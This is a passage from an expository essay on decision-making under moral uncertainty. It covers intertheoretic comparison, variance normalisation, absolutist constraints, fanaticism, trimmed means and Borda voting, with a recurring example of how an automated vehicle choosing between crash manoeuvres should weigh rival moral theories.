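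MacAskill and colleagues show that this test contradicts itself. Suppose two 16-year-olds will each live nine more years if they receive a drug. Saving both is twice as good as saving one on both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, so by Sepielli's test saving one is worth the same on each theory. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving one is worth √25 - √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points. But if the two people are 64, saving one is worth √73 - √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian point is worth about 16.5 utilitarian points. Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of this objection.

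Tarsney looks for shared content instead of matching ratios. His example is Clara, who is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure has value, but unsure whether beauty has value too. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 - p in a theory on which both do. He calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory an aestheton. Since Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, she can work out the expected value of an option O as

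EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 - p) × aesthetons(O).

For example, if p is 0.7, an option with 8 hedons and 10 aesthetons is worth 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11, so it beats an option with 10 hedons and no aesthetons.

This answer is convincing for Clara, but Tarsney admits that he picked a favourable case. He gives a variant in which Clara would believe the pleasure-only theory mainly if value were an objective feature of the world, and the mixed theory mainly if value depended on what people care about. Pleasure still has value on both theories, but she has no obvious reason to think it has the same amount on each. Tarsney claims only that the theories within some groups, which he calls comparability classes, have enough in common to be compared. If so, doubts about other pairs of theories don't count against hedging in general.

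Theories 1 and 3 seem to belong to one group. On both, Pavement and Wall are bad because of the risk to a single person, so the two-point gap between those manoeuvres can serve as a common unit. Theory 2 has no such overlap with either, and the doubt about the verdict comes from Theory 2's unit.

Tarsney links two theories that don't overlap through a mixed theory, which can serve as a bridge for someone who gives it some credence. For the crash, this would be a fourth theory on which both expected deaths and moving danger onto uninvolved people matter. If, on this theory, moving the danger to the bystander is as bad in itself as one expected death, Theory 2's score of -10 for Pavement is correct as it stands, because an expected death is worth ten points on Theory 1. If moving the danger is as bad as three expected deaths, k is 3 and the vehicle should stay in its lane. The question for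 the engineers would then be whether turning a car towards a bystander is worse than about 1.93 expected deaths, which ordinary people can at least understand.

The bridge works only if every mixed theory they take seriously gives the same rate. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with three theories. On the first, pleasure trades one for one with knowledge; on the second, knowledge trades one for one with beauty; and on the third, one unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. The first two theories together make a unit of beauty worth one unit of pleasure, but the third makes it worth two. Tarsney would reply that she should keep the value of pleasure constant across theories unless she has some belief that explains why it changes. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what he has to prove, since a sceptic denies that she needs any view about how pleasure on one theory compares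 with pleasure on another. Engineers could also easily disagree about the bystander by a factor of three or more, and the bridge would then move their disagreement rather than resolve it.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues' own solution comes from a debate about physical quantities. Some philosophers think an object's mass is only a matter of how it compares with other objects. Others think each object has a certain mass in its own right, so a universe in which everything was twice as massive would differ from ours even though all comparisons between objects would be the same. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choiceworthiness. If each option has an amount of choiceworthiness in its own right, one can compare the amount it would have if Theory 1 were true with the amount it would have if Theory 2 were true, whether or not the theories share anything else.

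MacAskill and colleagues support this with the example of a woman who used to think her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She might have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. Her new ranking of options is the same either way, and so are the ratios of the differences in value between options. But it would make sense for her to feel disappointed in the first case and not in the second. They call the second view an amplified version of the first, because more is at stake on it.

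If they are right, tripling Theory 2's scores can turn it into a different theory, on which moving danger to another person is three times as serious. The engineers should then divide their 0.35 credence among the versions of Theory 2. MacAskill and colleagues suggest doing this as one would with any other moral views, using intuitions about cases and more general arguments, which are sometimes enough. For instance, they think it clearly implausible that a year of healthy life is worth a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism.

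It is much less helpful when the answer depends on whether k is 1.5 or 2.5. If the engineers split their credence in Theory 2 equally between versions with k = 1 and k = 3, the average is 2, which is just enough to keep the vehicle in its lane. Giving 99% of that credence to the version with k = 1 and 1% to a version with k = 100 would also keep it there, since the average is then 1.99. In that case, a version with a total credence of only 0.0035 would determine who is put in danger, which is a mild case of fanaticism. The universal scale may explain what it would mean to get the rate right, but the engineers would still have little idea what the rate is.

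### Working backwards from the decision

One could also try to derive the rate from judgements about what people should do when they are unsure. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% credence in a theory that favours B, and it is clear that she should choose A. If she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, the gap between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. Jacob Ross suggested this method too. Stefan Riedener has developed a similar idea into what he calls constructivism, on which comparisons between theories result from reasonable deliberation about what an uncertain person ought to do, and are not facts to be discovered.

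MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. They imagine Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to people in extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to give, but people think so because they can already see that much more is at stake on Singer's view, so that judgement can't be what makes the comparison of stakes true.

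A constructivist could accept that people often reason in this direction and still deny that any deeper fact underlies the comparison. Engineers could also use the method in practice, setting the rate from cases where everyone agrees and then applying it to harder ones. In the three-manoeuvre case, though, the reasoning could become circular. If the engineers judge that the vehicle should hit the wall, k must be below 1.93, and if they judge that it should stay in its lane, k must be above 1.93. A company that chose k this way couldn't then cite k as its reason for the manoeuvre.

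### Equalising range or variance

Statistical normalisation avoids these judgements by rescaling every theory to a common spread. Lockhart proposed equalising the range, so that each theory gives its best available option 1 and its worst 0. On Theory 1, Stay scores 0, Pavement 0.5 and Wall 1. In the same order, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.8 on Theory 2, and 1, 0 and 0.67 on Theory 3. After weighting by credence, Wall gets 0.85, Stay 0.60 and Pavement 0.20.

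Lockhart compared his rule to giving every voter an equal vote. Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Tarsney reports another of Sepielli's objections, that the exchange rate between the same two theories changes from one decision to the next, so the rule can require a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

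Using the same range for all conceivable choices would keep the rate constant but cause a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is to force 10 billion people to live in agony. Her other 1% is in a theory on which every act is either permitted or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. If the two ranges are equal, lying to a murderer to save her family is as bad on the second theory as all that agony is on the first. She then shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

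MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the theories' variances. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. Theory 1's scores have a mean of -8, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.67, and their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1.63. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives -1.22, 0 and 1.22. The standard deviations of Theories 2 and 3 are 4.32 and 1.25, and the same steps give the rest of the table.

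| | Stay | Pavement | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.40) | -1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.35) | 0.93 | -1.39 | 0.46 |
| Theory 3 (credence 0.25) | 1.07 | -1.34 | 0.27 |
| Credence-weighted total | 0.10 | -0.82 | 0.72 |

Wall beats Stay by about 0.62. Tripling Theory 2's original scores now makes no difference, because it triples their standard deviation as well.

The argument for equalising variance is that it gives each theory equal say, so that its influence depends only on one's credence in it. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision. MacAskill and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. Theory 1's scores can be plotted as the point (-10, -8, -6) in three-dimensional space. The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (-8, -8, -8), which is √8, or about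 2.83, away. For Theory 2 the distance is √56, or about 7.48. So with the original scores, Theory 2 has more than twice as much influence as Theory 1 for the same credence. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising the variance makes them equal.

Their second argument is based on voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet how a person will divide their credence among the theories. If the theories have equal say, adding a tiny amount of credence to any one of them should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Owen Cotton-Barratt proved that only equalising the variance meets this condition, if the improvement is measured on the same normalised scale used to make the decision.

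These are good arguments for variance over range, but they don't show that the stakes are equal, and MacAskill and colleagues don't think they are. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans and another also counts animals, at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 points on the first and 500 on the second, and the obvious view is that a human life is worth the same on both. Any method that equalises the theories' spread contradicts this. Equalising the range, for instance, cuts the value of the 100 humans on the second theory from 100 points to 20. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising the variance only for theories that can't be compared, where there is no fact about which has more at stake.

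The engineers therefore have to decide whether Theory 2 is comparable with the others before they can use this method. If it is, and k is really 3, equalising the variance wrongly sends the passenger into the wall. The method also implies its own exchange rate, with a point on Theory 1 worth about 2.65 points on Theory 2. That rate is so high mainly because Pavement does so badly on Theory 2, so the verdict depends partly on which other options are listed, even ones nobody would choose.

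### Leaving out the theories

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Carr argues that people can maximise expected value without comparing theories. They should assign credences directly to claims about how good each option really is, whichever theory is true. In the same way, a traveller can estimate the price of the cheapest flight to Rome without knowing which airline sells it. To find an option's expected value, they multiply each value it might have by their credence that this is its true value, then add the results.

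Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that this works if all the possible values share a unit, but asks how anyone could be justified in thinking they do. He imagines a man who is unsure whether he may eat fish, because he can't decide whether to trust Peter Singer or W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher who held that people have several basic duties. The man finds a blog post in which Singer gives a numerical function for deciding such questions, and an old manuscript in which Ross gives another. He no longer has to think about their theories. But he has no reason to believe that a point on Singer's function is worth the same as a point on Ross's, so he is no better off.

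Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems to her to hardly matter compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is mere prejudice. She first assumes that the intuition is right and gives eating the fish 1 and avoiding it -1. Then she assumes that it is wrong. Going without food she craves is just as bad for her as before, so avoiding the fish still gets -1, but eating it now gets -6. With credence 0.5 in each assumption, eating has an expected value of -2.5 and avoiding has -1, so she should avoid the fish.

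Inti can compare the numbers because she chose them all herself, in one unit. She could still compare them if she thought of her two assumptions as theories. Aboodi concludes that Carr's method can work, but probably only for people who could have compared theories without it, and this seems right. He also thinks the man's difficulty is typical of people whose uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement with their peers. This is a problem for a car maker or a ministry. A single engineer with mixed feelings about the bystander might be like Inti, but a committee that takes Theory 1 from one adviser and Theory 2 from another is in the same position as the man with the blog post and the manuscript.

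### Asking what the agent wants

Makins thinks philosophers have borrowed decision theory but left out the desires of the person deciding, which are essential to it. In ordinary decision theory the numbers represent someone's desires, but in MEC they come from the moral theories, so nothing puts them on one scale. He proposes that people ask how much they desire an option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

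His example is a lottery winner who has 0.4 credence in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory on which she has special duties to her family. Giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the first theory and 40 on the second. Giving it to her family scores 10 and 60. Under MEC the charity wins by 424 to 40, mostly because of the 1,000. Suppose she instead asks what she would want if each theory were true. If the impartial theory were true, her desire to help the charity might have strength 8 and her desire to help her family strength 4, because she would still love her family. If the other theory were true, the strengths might be 3 for the charity and 9 for her family. Weighted by her credences, the family then wins by 7 to 5.

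All these numbers describe one person's desires, so she can compare them as easily as she compares her other desires. A theory with enormous stakes can dominate her decision only if she would care enormously if it were true. The method works even for moral codes that have no numbers. Someone who half believes in the Ten Commandments, for example, can still say how much she would want to avoid coveting if they were binding.

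The drawback is that morality has less control over the answer. Makins accepts that people's desires are a compromise between their moral commitments and their self-interest. On his account, someone who would barely care even if Singer were right about poverty can therefore give Singer's view almost no weight without being irrational. That may be acceptable in a theory of rational choice, but it is less acceptable as advice to someone who wants to know what a conscientious person would do.

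It is even less suitable for a public body, which has no desires of its own. A transport ministry could use the desires of its officials or of the public, but it would have to add up different people's desires. Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. The difficulty has the same form as the Scale Problem, since each person's preferences fix the ratios between gaps but not the unit. The ministry could instead declare how much weight it will give to moving danger onto a bystander, supposing that Theory 2 is true. Outsiders could check whether the ministry kept to this declaration, but it would be a policy decision about k and would need some other justification.

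A car maker has something like desires, since it wants to sell cars. But it sells them to passengers, so it might well want the vehicle to avoid the wall whichever moral theory is true. A lottery winner can reasonably consider her self-interest when deciding what to do with her own money, but it is hard to defend a car maker doing the same when the people at risk are pedestrians who have no say in the design.

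### Theories that only rank

Carr calls everything so far the "easy" problem of intertheoretic comparison, because each theory assigns numbers to the options and the only difficulty is that the units may not match. Her "hard" problem arises when someone has credence in a theory that only ranks the options. Suppose option A scores -83 and option B scores 23 on one theory, while a second theory only ranks A above B. An exchange rate won't help, because the second theory has no numbers to convert.

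Treating both theories as rankings and holding a vote would ignore the 106-point gap under the first theory. Scoring the options by rank would be arbitrary, as it is on any ordinal scale.

Carr doubts that any credible theory consists only of a ranking. She compares giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving it $4,999 and bombing a school. If a theory only ranked these options, then, absurdly, we couldn't say that bombing the school is much worse than giving $4,999, while giving $4,999 is only slightly worse than giving $5,000. She thinks it is more likely that some theories have rough quantities. Chile's latitude is best given as a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, and a theory might similarly give an option's choiceworthiness as a range.

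This suits Theory 2 quite well, because few people who object to moving danger onto others could say that doing it to the passenger is exactly a fifth as bad as doing it to a bystander. With the other two theories as they are, Wall beats Stay as long as the gap between them on Theory 2 is less than about 3.86 points. If supporters of Theory 2 would accept any gap from 1 to 3 points, the vehicle should hit the wall and no more exact figure is needed, but the calculation doesn't settle the choice if they would accept any gap from 1 to 6.

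Carr accepts that when a theory really is just a ranking, her approach will usually rule out an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. If Theory 2 were like that, the engineers could rule out Pavement, which is worse than Wall on all three theories, but they would have no guidance on whether to endanger the two pedestrians or the passenger.

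## What if a theory forbids an option absolutely?

Theory 2's supporters treat moving danger onto a bystander as a serious wrong that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Many duty-based theories are stricter. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. Engineers who give such a theory even a little credence have to fit it into MEC, and the main ways of doing so give very different results.

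The obvious way to represent an absolute prohibition is to score the forbidden option at minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues test this with the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 points, and 1% in a theory on which lying is never permissible. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so under MEC he shouldn't lie, and the same holds for any credence above zero in the second theory. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die. Most real options are infinitely wrong on some theory and infinitely right on another, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this "simply breaks MEC".

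Jacob Ross suggested that people should have at most an infinitesimal credence in theories that forbid an option absolutely. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is overconfident, because people would have reason to reconsider if all their intellectual peers became absolutists after long reflection, or if God announced that absolutism was true.

Lexical priority is another way to represent a ban. Each option gets two scores, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. The first score is -1 if the option breaches the ban and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value depends only on the probability of a breach. This avoids undefined sums, but an option with a 0.500001 chance of a breach is worse than one with a 0.5 chance, even if the first would save a thousand more lives. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the same fault in surreal numbers,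 which include infinite quantities that shrink when multiplied by a probability. They make options comparable again, but any ordinary chance of an infinite wrong still outweighs every finite consideration.

MacAskill and colleagues use lexical scores to suggest a way out for Doug. His two theories could agree about how bad a lie is, with lives serving only as tie-breakers on absolutism. Doug should then lie as long as he has at least a ninety-ninth as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism, or only about 0.01%. They admit that it is more natural to assume the theories agree about the value of a life, which makes lying infinitely worse on absolutism. The original problem also remains, because a theory with a ten-thousandth of Doug's credence still determines what he should do, even if the answer is more welcome.

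A third way is to use a large but finite penalty. If a theory permits killing one person only to save a thousand, killing can count as a thousand times as bad as letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that finite numbers can represent an absolute ban, provided that benefits have a ceiling. Suppose that saving lives never adds more than 100 points in total and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but a risk of killing below 10% subtracts less than 100 points, so a large enough benefit can justify it. Most people think about driving in a similar way. The drawback is that extra lives count for almost nothing near the ceiling, so a slightly better chance of saving some large number of people beats a slightly worse chance of saving any larger number, however large.

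### How a tiny credence takes over

Finite penalties keep MEC working but don't prevent fanaticism. Theory 1 favours Wall over Stay by 4 points. Suppose a rival theory condemns Wall by 1,000,000 points, and the engineers have credence p in the rival and 1 - p in Theory 1. The rival controls the choice when

1,000,000 × p > 4 × (1 - p),

which means when p is above about four in a million. In the full three-manoeuvre case it needs even less, because Wall leads Stay by only 0.65 points. If Theories 1, 2 and 3 share the remaining credence in their old proportions, the rival takes over at about 0.65 in a million. Engineers who were 99.9999% sure that the rival was false would still have to obey it.

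Makins calls this "swamping" and distinguishes it from the problem of infinite values, where MEC may give no answer. With huge but finite values, MEC gives a clear answer that hardly anyone accepts. He points out that swamping comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes MEC attractive, so it is hard to remove swamping without weakening that sensitivity.

### Bans on acts that only risk the harm

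None of the three manoeuvres is certain to kill anyone, so an absolutist has to explain how a ban on killing applies to a risk of killing. Forbidding every such risk would rule out driving a friend to the airport, but forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would make the ban almost useless, since hardly anything is certain. The natural compromise is to permit an act only if its probability of breaching the ban is below some threshold, t. An obvious worry is that nobody can explain why t should be, say, 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

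*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a deeper problem. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and each skier can be stopped only by shooting him. The shooter may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent person who endangers others by accident, and he can't tell which these skiers are. Suppose he may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below a threshold, t, of 0.1, and each skier has an independent 0.08 chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 - 0.92², or about 0.15, so shooting both is forbidden. If the shooter judges each shot separately, he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both, which is bizarre.

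Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim, not to the shooter's total risk of doing wrong. Each skier's chance of being wronged is only 0.08, so the shooter may kill both, regardless of how many bullets it takes. This solves the original case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two rejoinders. The puzzle returns when one person faces several separate risks. Michael Huemer also objected that the approach favours spreading risk across many people. With the threshold t at 0.1, it would permit exposing a hundred people to a 9% risk of death each (nine expected deaths) but forbid exposing one person to an 11% risk.

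In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from the principle that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have the same chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates the heads ticket. Choosing a dominated option seems impossible to justify.

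In Tarsney's example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise has infinite value and breaking one has infinite disvalue. If he made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If the probability that he promised is 0.5, painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of that. The two options are equally likely to be worth at least 20, and only painting can have infinite value, so painting dominates. If the probability is 0.49, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so neither option dominates. The comparison thus gives a threshold of 0.5 without multiplying anything by infinity.

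The threshold is very lax, though. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't disregard a 49% chance that the person she is sentencing is innocent, and suggests that absolutists could add stricter principles. But a stricter principle would need its own threshold, and we would again have to ask where that came from.

Tarsney argues that shooting both skiers with one bullet is still two choices if the shooter could have killed either alone. If the shooter can only kill both or neither, it is one choice, and the ban forbids it. Tarsney admits this is counterintuitive but thinks absolutists have to accept something like it. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may presumably each do so, and one person may do so a thousand times. If she may press a thousand buttons, each carrying out one of these acts, she may presumably press one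 master button that triggers them all. Yet the master button is about 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person and will kill ten on average. If she may press it, it is hard to explain why she may not kill ten people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolutist can't allow. Tarsney thinks the least implausible way to block this argument is to forbid pressing the master button when it is the only button available.

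A car maker is in roughly this position, because installing one rule in thousands of vehicles is a single choice that covers all their emergencies. If Tarsney is right about where to stop, an absolute ban could forbid a company to install a rule that each driver could permissibly follow. One alternative is Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This principle might justify putting automated vehicles on the road, but it doesn't determine whether they should hit the wall.

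### When every option breaches the ban

Whether the three-manoeuvre case has a permissible option depends first on how the ban is worded. A ban on moving deadly danger onto someone who was safe rules out Pavement and Wall but permits Stay. Each manoeuvre exposes somebody to at least a 0.5 risk of death, so a ban on killing forbids all three if its risk threshold is 0.5 or lower. If each forbidden manoeuvre scores minus infinity, all three then tie. Even a tiny credence in the ban would prevent MEC from ranking them, however much the other theories disagreed about them.

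An absolutist could instead choose the least serious breach, but seriousness can be measured in several ways. The top row below assumes that the two pedestrians' risks are independent.

| | Stay | Pavement | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing anyone | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected number killed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each row ranks the manoeuvres in a different order. Under lexical priority, the vehicle minimises the chance of a breach and hits the wall. Under Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's approach, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 permits only Stay. Counting expected deaths favours Wall, but this is Theory 1's measure, so absolutists who used it would become consequentialists in every emergency of this kind. The vehicle therefore can't use "Never kill" until someone adds a rule for ranking killings.

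### Capping, rescaling, ignoring or accepting extreme stakes

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to fanaticism is that it also arises from doubt about facts, so a solution there will probably work for moral doubt too. Baker is sceptical. One popular solution is to put a ceiling on utility, which is reasonable for someone who would rather have $1 million than a tiny chance of unlimited money. But on total utilitarianism, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last, and people can't change this by deciding to care less. They could switch to a version with a ceiling, but they would still have some credence in the version without one, and that would be enough for that version to determine their choices.

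Equalising the theories' variances stops the takeover, but Baker objects that it also makes MEC insensitive to stakes. If Wall and Stay are the only options in the calculation, the gap between them becomes the same size on every theory, so the vehicle takes whichever manoeuvre has more credence behind it, as it would under My Favourite Option.

People could also ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risky acts if we ignore small chances of violating a duty. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and, as with My Favourite Theory, the result depends on how finely we divide the theories. Small probabilities also add up. If a maker ignored a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of a billion trips, a thousand people would die on average. This last objection is weaker against ignoring an improbable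 moral theory. The theory is either true on every trip or false on every trip, so more trips don't make the maker more likely to have ignored a true theory.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, as Wilkinson (2020) does in *In defence of fanaticism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple argument for a weak form of it. Suppose one option is certain to benefit one person, chosen at random from a million. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit each, and otherwise does nothing. Everyone has the same chance of benefiting either way and would gain more from the second option, so it seems better. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The argument is strong when the stakes are benefits to individual people, but it less clearly supports obeying an improbable ban, because the ban's enormous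 penalty isn't made up of anyone's benefits. Accepting fanaticism also has strange results, such as sometimes preferring a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes.

### Trimming the extremes

The other approach, besides letting the theories bargain, is to replace MEC's average with something less sensitive to extreme scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person. The left room has four registered residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because two expected lives outweigh one, and 0.01 in a duty to rescue the person in plain danger.

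| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | -1 | -10,000 | -100.99 |
| Right room | -2 | -1,000 | -11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot enters the right room. Szabo and colleagues chose the large numbers assigned to the duty, so the example shows what follows from such stakes but is not evidence that any real duty has them.

Their main contribution is a definition. They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the final ranking and overrule the original theories. They then prove results for four rules:

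- MEC is fanatical for every k, however small.
- Maximin, which selects the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, is also fanatical for every k, since it ignores credences altogether.
- The trimmed mean discards an option's highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end, before averaging. It resists theories with a total credence of k or less but can't resist anything above that.
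- Highest Median, which compares each option's credence-weighted middle score, is never fanatical.

Trimming 10% from each end removes the duty from the robot's calculation, so the robot enters the left room. In the three-manoeuvre case, the same trimming would remove a rival theory that had 0.1% credence and penalized Wall by 1,000,000 points, so the vehicle would still hit the wall. If the rival had 11% credence, the trimming would not remove it entirely, and its penalty would determine the choice.

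Highest Median gives a surprising result in the original case, which contains no fanatical theory. The middle scores are -5 for Stay, -8 for Pavement and -6 for Wall, so the vehicle stays in its lane. The rule ignores how much worse Stay is than Wall on Theory 1. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback, noting that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice under Highest Median, however much the options differ on the other theories. They favour a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. But 10% trimming would also exclude a sensible theory with 8% credence on which an option is an atrocity, and a cautious person would want to take that theory into account.

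### Theories that permit without requiring

Some theories let people choose freely between options of different moral quality. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, imagine someone who can save five strangers from a runaway trolley by letting it crush her legs. Common-sense morality permits this but doesn't require it. Under MEC, both choices are appropriate only if their totals are equal, even if she is almost certain that common-sense morality is correct.

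Kaczmarek and Lloyd therefore give each option two scores. Requiring strength measures how strongly the reasons for an option count towards making it obligatory, and justifying strength measures how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. Following the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, they suggest that a woman's right over her own body could justify keeping her legs without requiring it. Suppose she divides her credence equally between this view and a demanding one like Peter Singer's.

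| | Refuse: requiring | Refuse: justifying | Rescue: requiring and justifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz's view | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Singer's view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.25 | 5 |

Their rule, Expected Balance of Reasons, applies the test for permissibility to the averages. Refusing is appropriate because 5.25 is more than 5, and rescuing is appropriate because 5 is more than 0.5. If eight strangers were on the track, rescuing would have a requiring strength of 8, so she would have to do it.

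The rule is as fanatical as MEC, and the two are equivalent when justifying and requiring strengths are always equal. The rule can also approve an option that is wrong on every theory. Suppose one theory requires D with strength 10, another requires F with strength 10, and both give E a justifying strength of 6 but no requiring strength. With equal credences, D and F each have an average requiring strength of 5. E's average justifying strength is 6, so the rule counts E as appropriate even though both theories forbid it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this surprising but acceptable, and add that D and F are "super-appropriate" because stronger requiring reasons support them.

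On Muñoz's account, only the passenger can waive her right against harm, so the car maker isn't permitted to sacrifice her just because she may sacrifice herself. Driving her into the wall without her consent is more like a stranger pushing her onto the track than like self-sacrifice.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) discuss a vehicle that can save three pedestrians in a tunnel by swerving into the wall, which would probably kill its passenger. They suppose that the real tunnel is wider than the simulated one used to collect people's judgements, so the vehicle could instead scrape along the side, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. They argue that swerving into the wall then goes beyond what morality requires, and that the vehicle should give less credence to the utilitarian verdict in favour of it. Lowering the credence seems the wrong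 remedy, since a wider tunnel is no evidence against utilitarianism. Separate scores for requiring and justifying would represent the change more directly.

A trajectory planner must select one path even when two are appropriate. Engineers could program it to always take the super-appropriate one, but that would make every optional sacrifice compulsory.

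## Can rival theories vote, bargain or draw lots?

People who disagree can settle a matter by voting, bargaining or drawing lots, without measuring who cares most. Someone who is unsure how to convert one moral theory's scale into another's might settle conflicts between the theories in the same way.

MacAskill and colleagues develop the comparison with voting. Each theory is like a voter whose ballot is its ranking of the options, and each ballot is weighted by one's credence in the theory. They recommend this method only for theories that do no more than rank the options, because a ranked ballot discards any information about how much better one option is than another.

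### Voting by rank

In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and kill several people. If she orders a retrial, a riot is much less likely. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks convicting first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 34% in one that ranks a retrial first and convicting last; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and convicting last. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, although she is certain that a retrial is at least second best and 65% sure that convicting is worst. MacAskill and colleagues think she should order the retrial.

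The Borda rule gives this result. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Its credence-weighted score is the sum of its Borda scores on all the theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

| | Stay | Pavement | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.40) | -2 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.35) | 2 | -2 | 0 |
| Theory 3 (credence 0.25) | 2 | -2 | 0 |
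| Credence-weighted score | 0.4 | -1.2 | 0.8 |

Wall wins because no theory ranks it below second. Stay would win a series of head-to-head votes, beating each of the other options by 0.60 to 0.40. Many voting theorists prefer rules that always elect an option that wins all its head-to-head votes. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because gaining confidence in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander's credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and such a rule switches from the option that theory ranks second to the one it ranks third.

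The Borda scores are equally spaced, which looks arbitrary when the theories imply nothing about spacing. MacAskill and colleagues defend the spacing with a condition they call Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Among rules that award points by rank, only Borda's meets this condition. One could object that when two equally credible theories rank three options in opposite orders, the middle option should win as a sensible compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that favouring the middle option would be a kind of risk aversion, which they don't build into MEC either.

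### Deleting an option that nobody wanted

Pavement is worse than Wall on all three theories, so it seems that removing it from the list should change nothing. But with two options left, each theory gives 1 to the better and -1 to the worse:

- Stay: 0.40 × (-1) + 0.60 × 1 = 0.2
- Wall: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (-1) = -0.2

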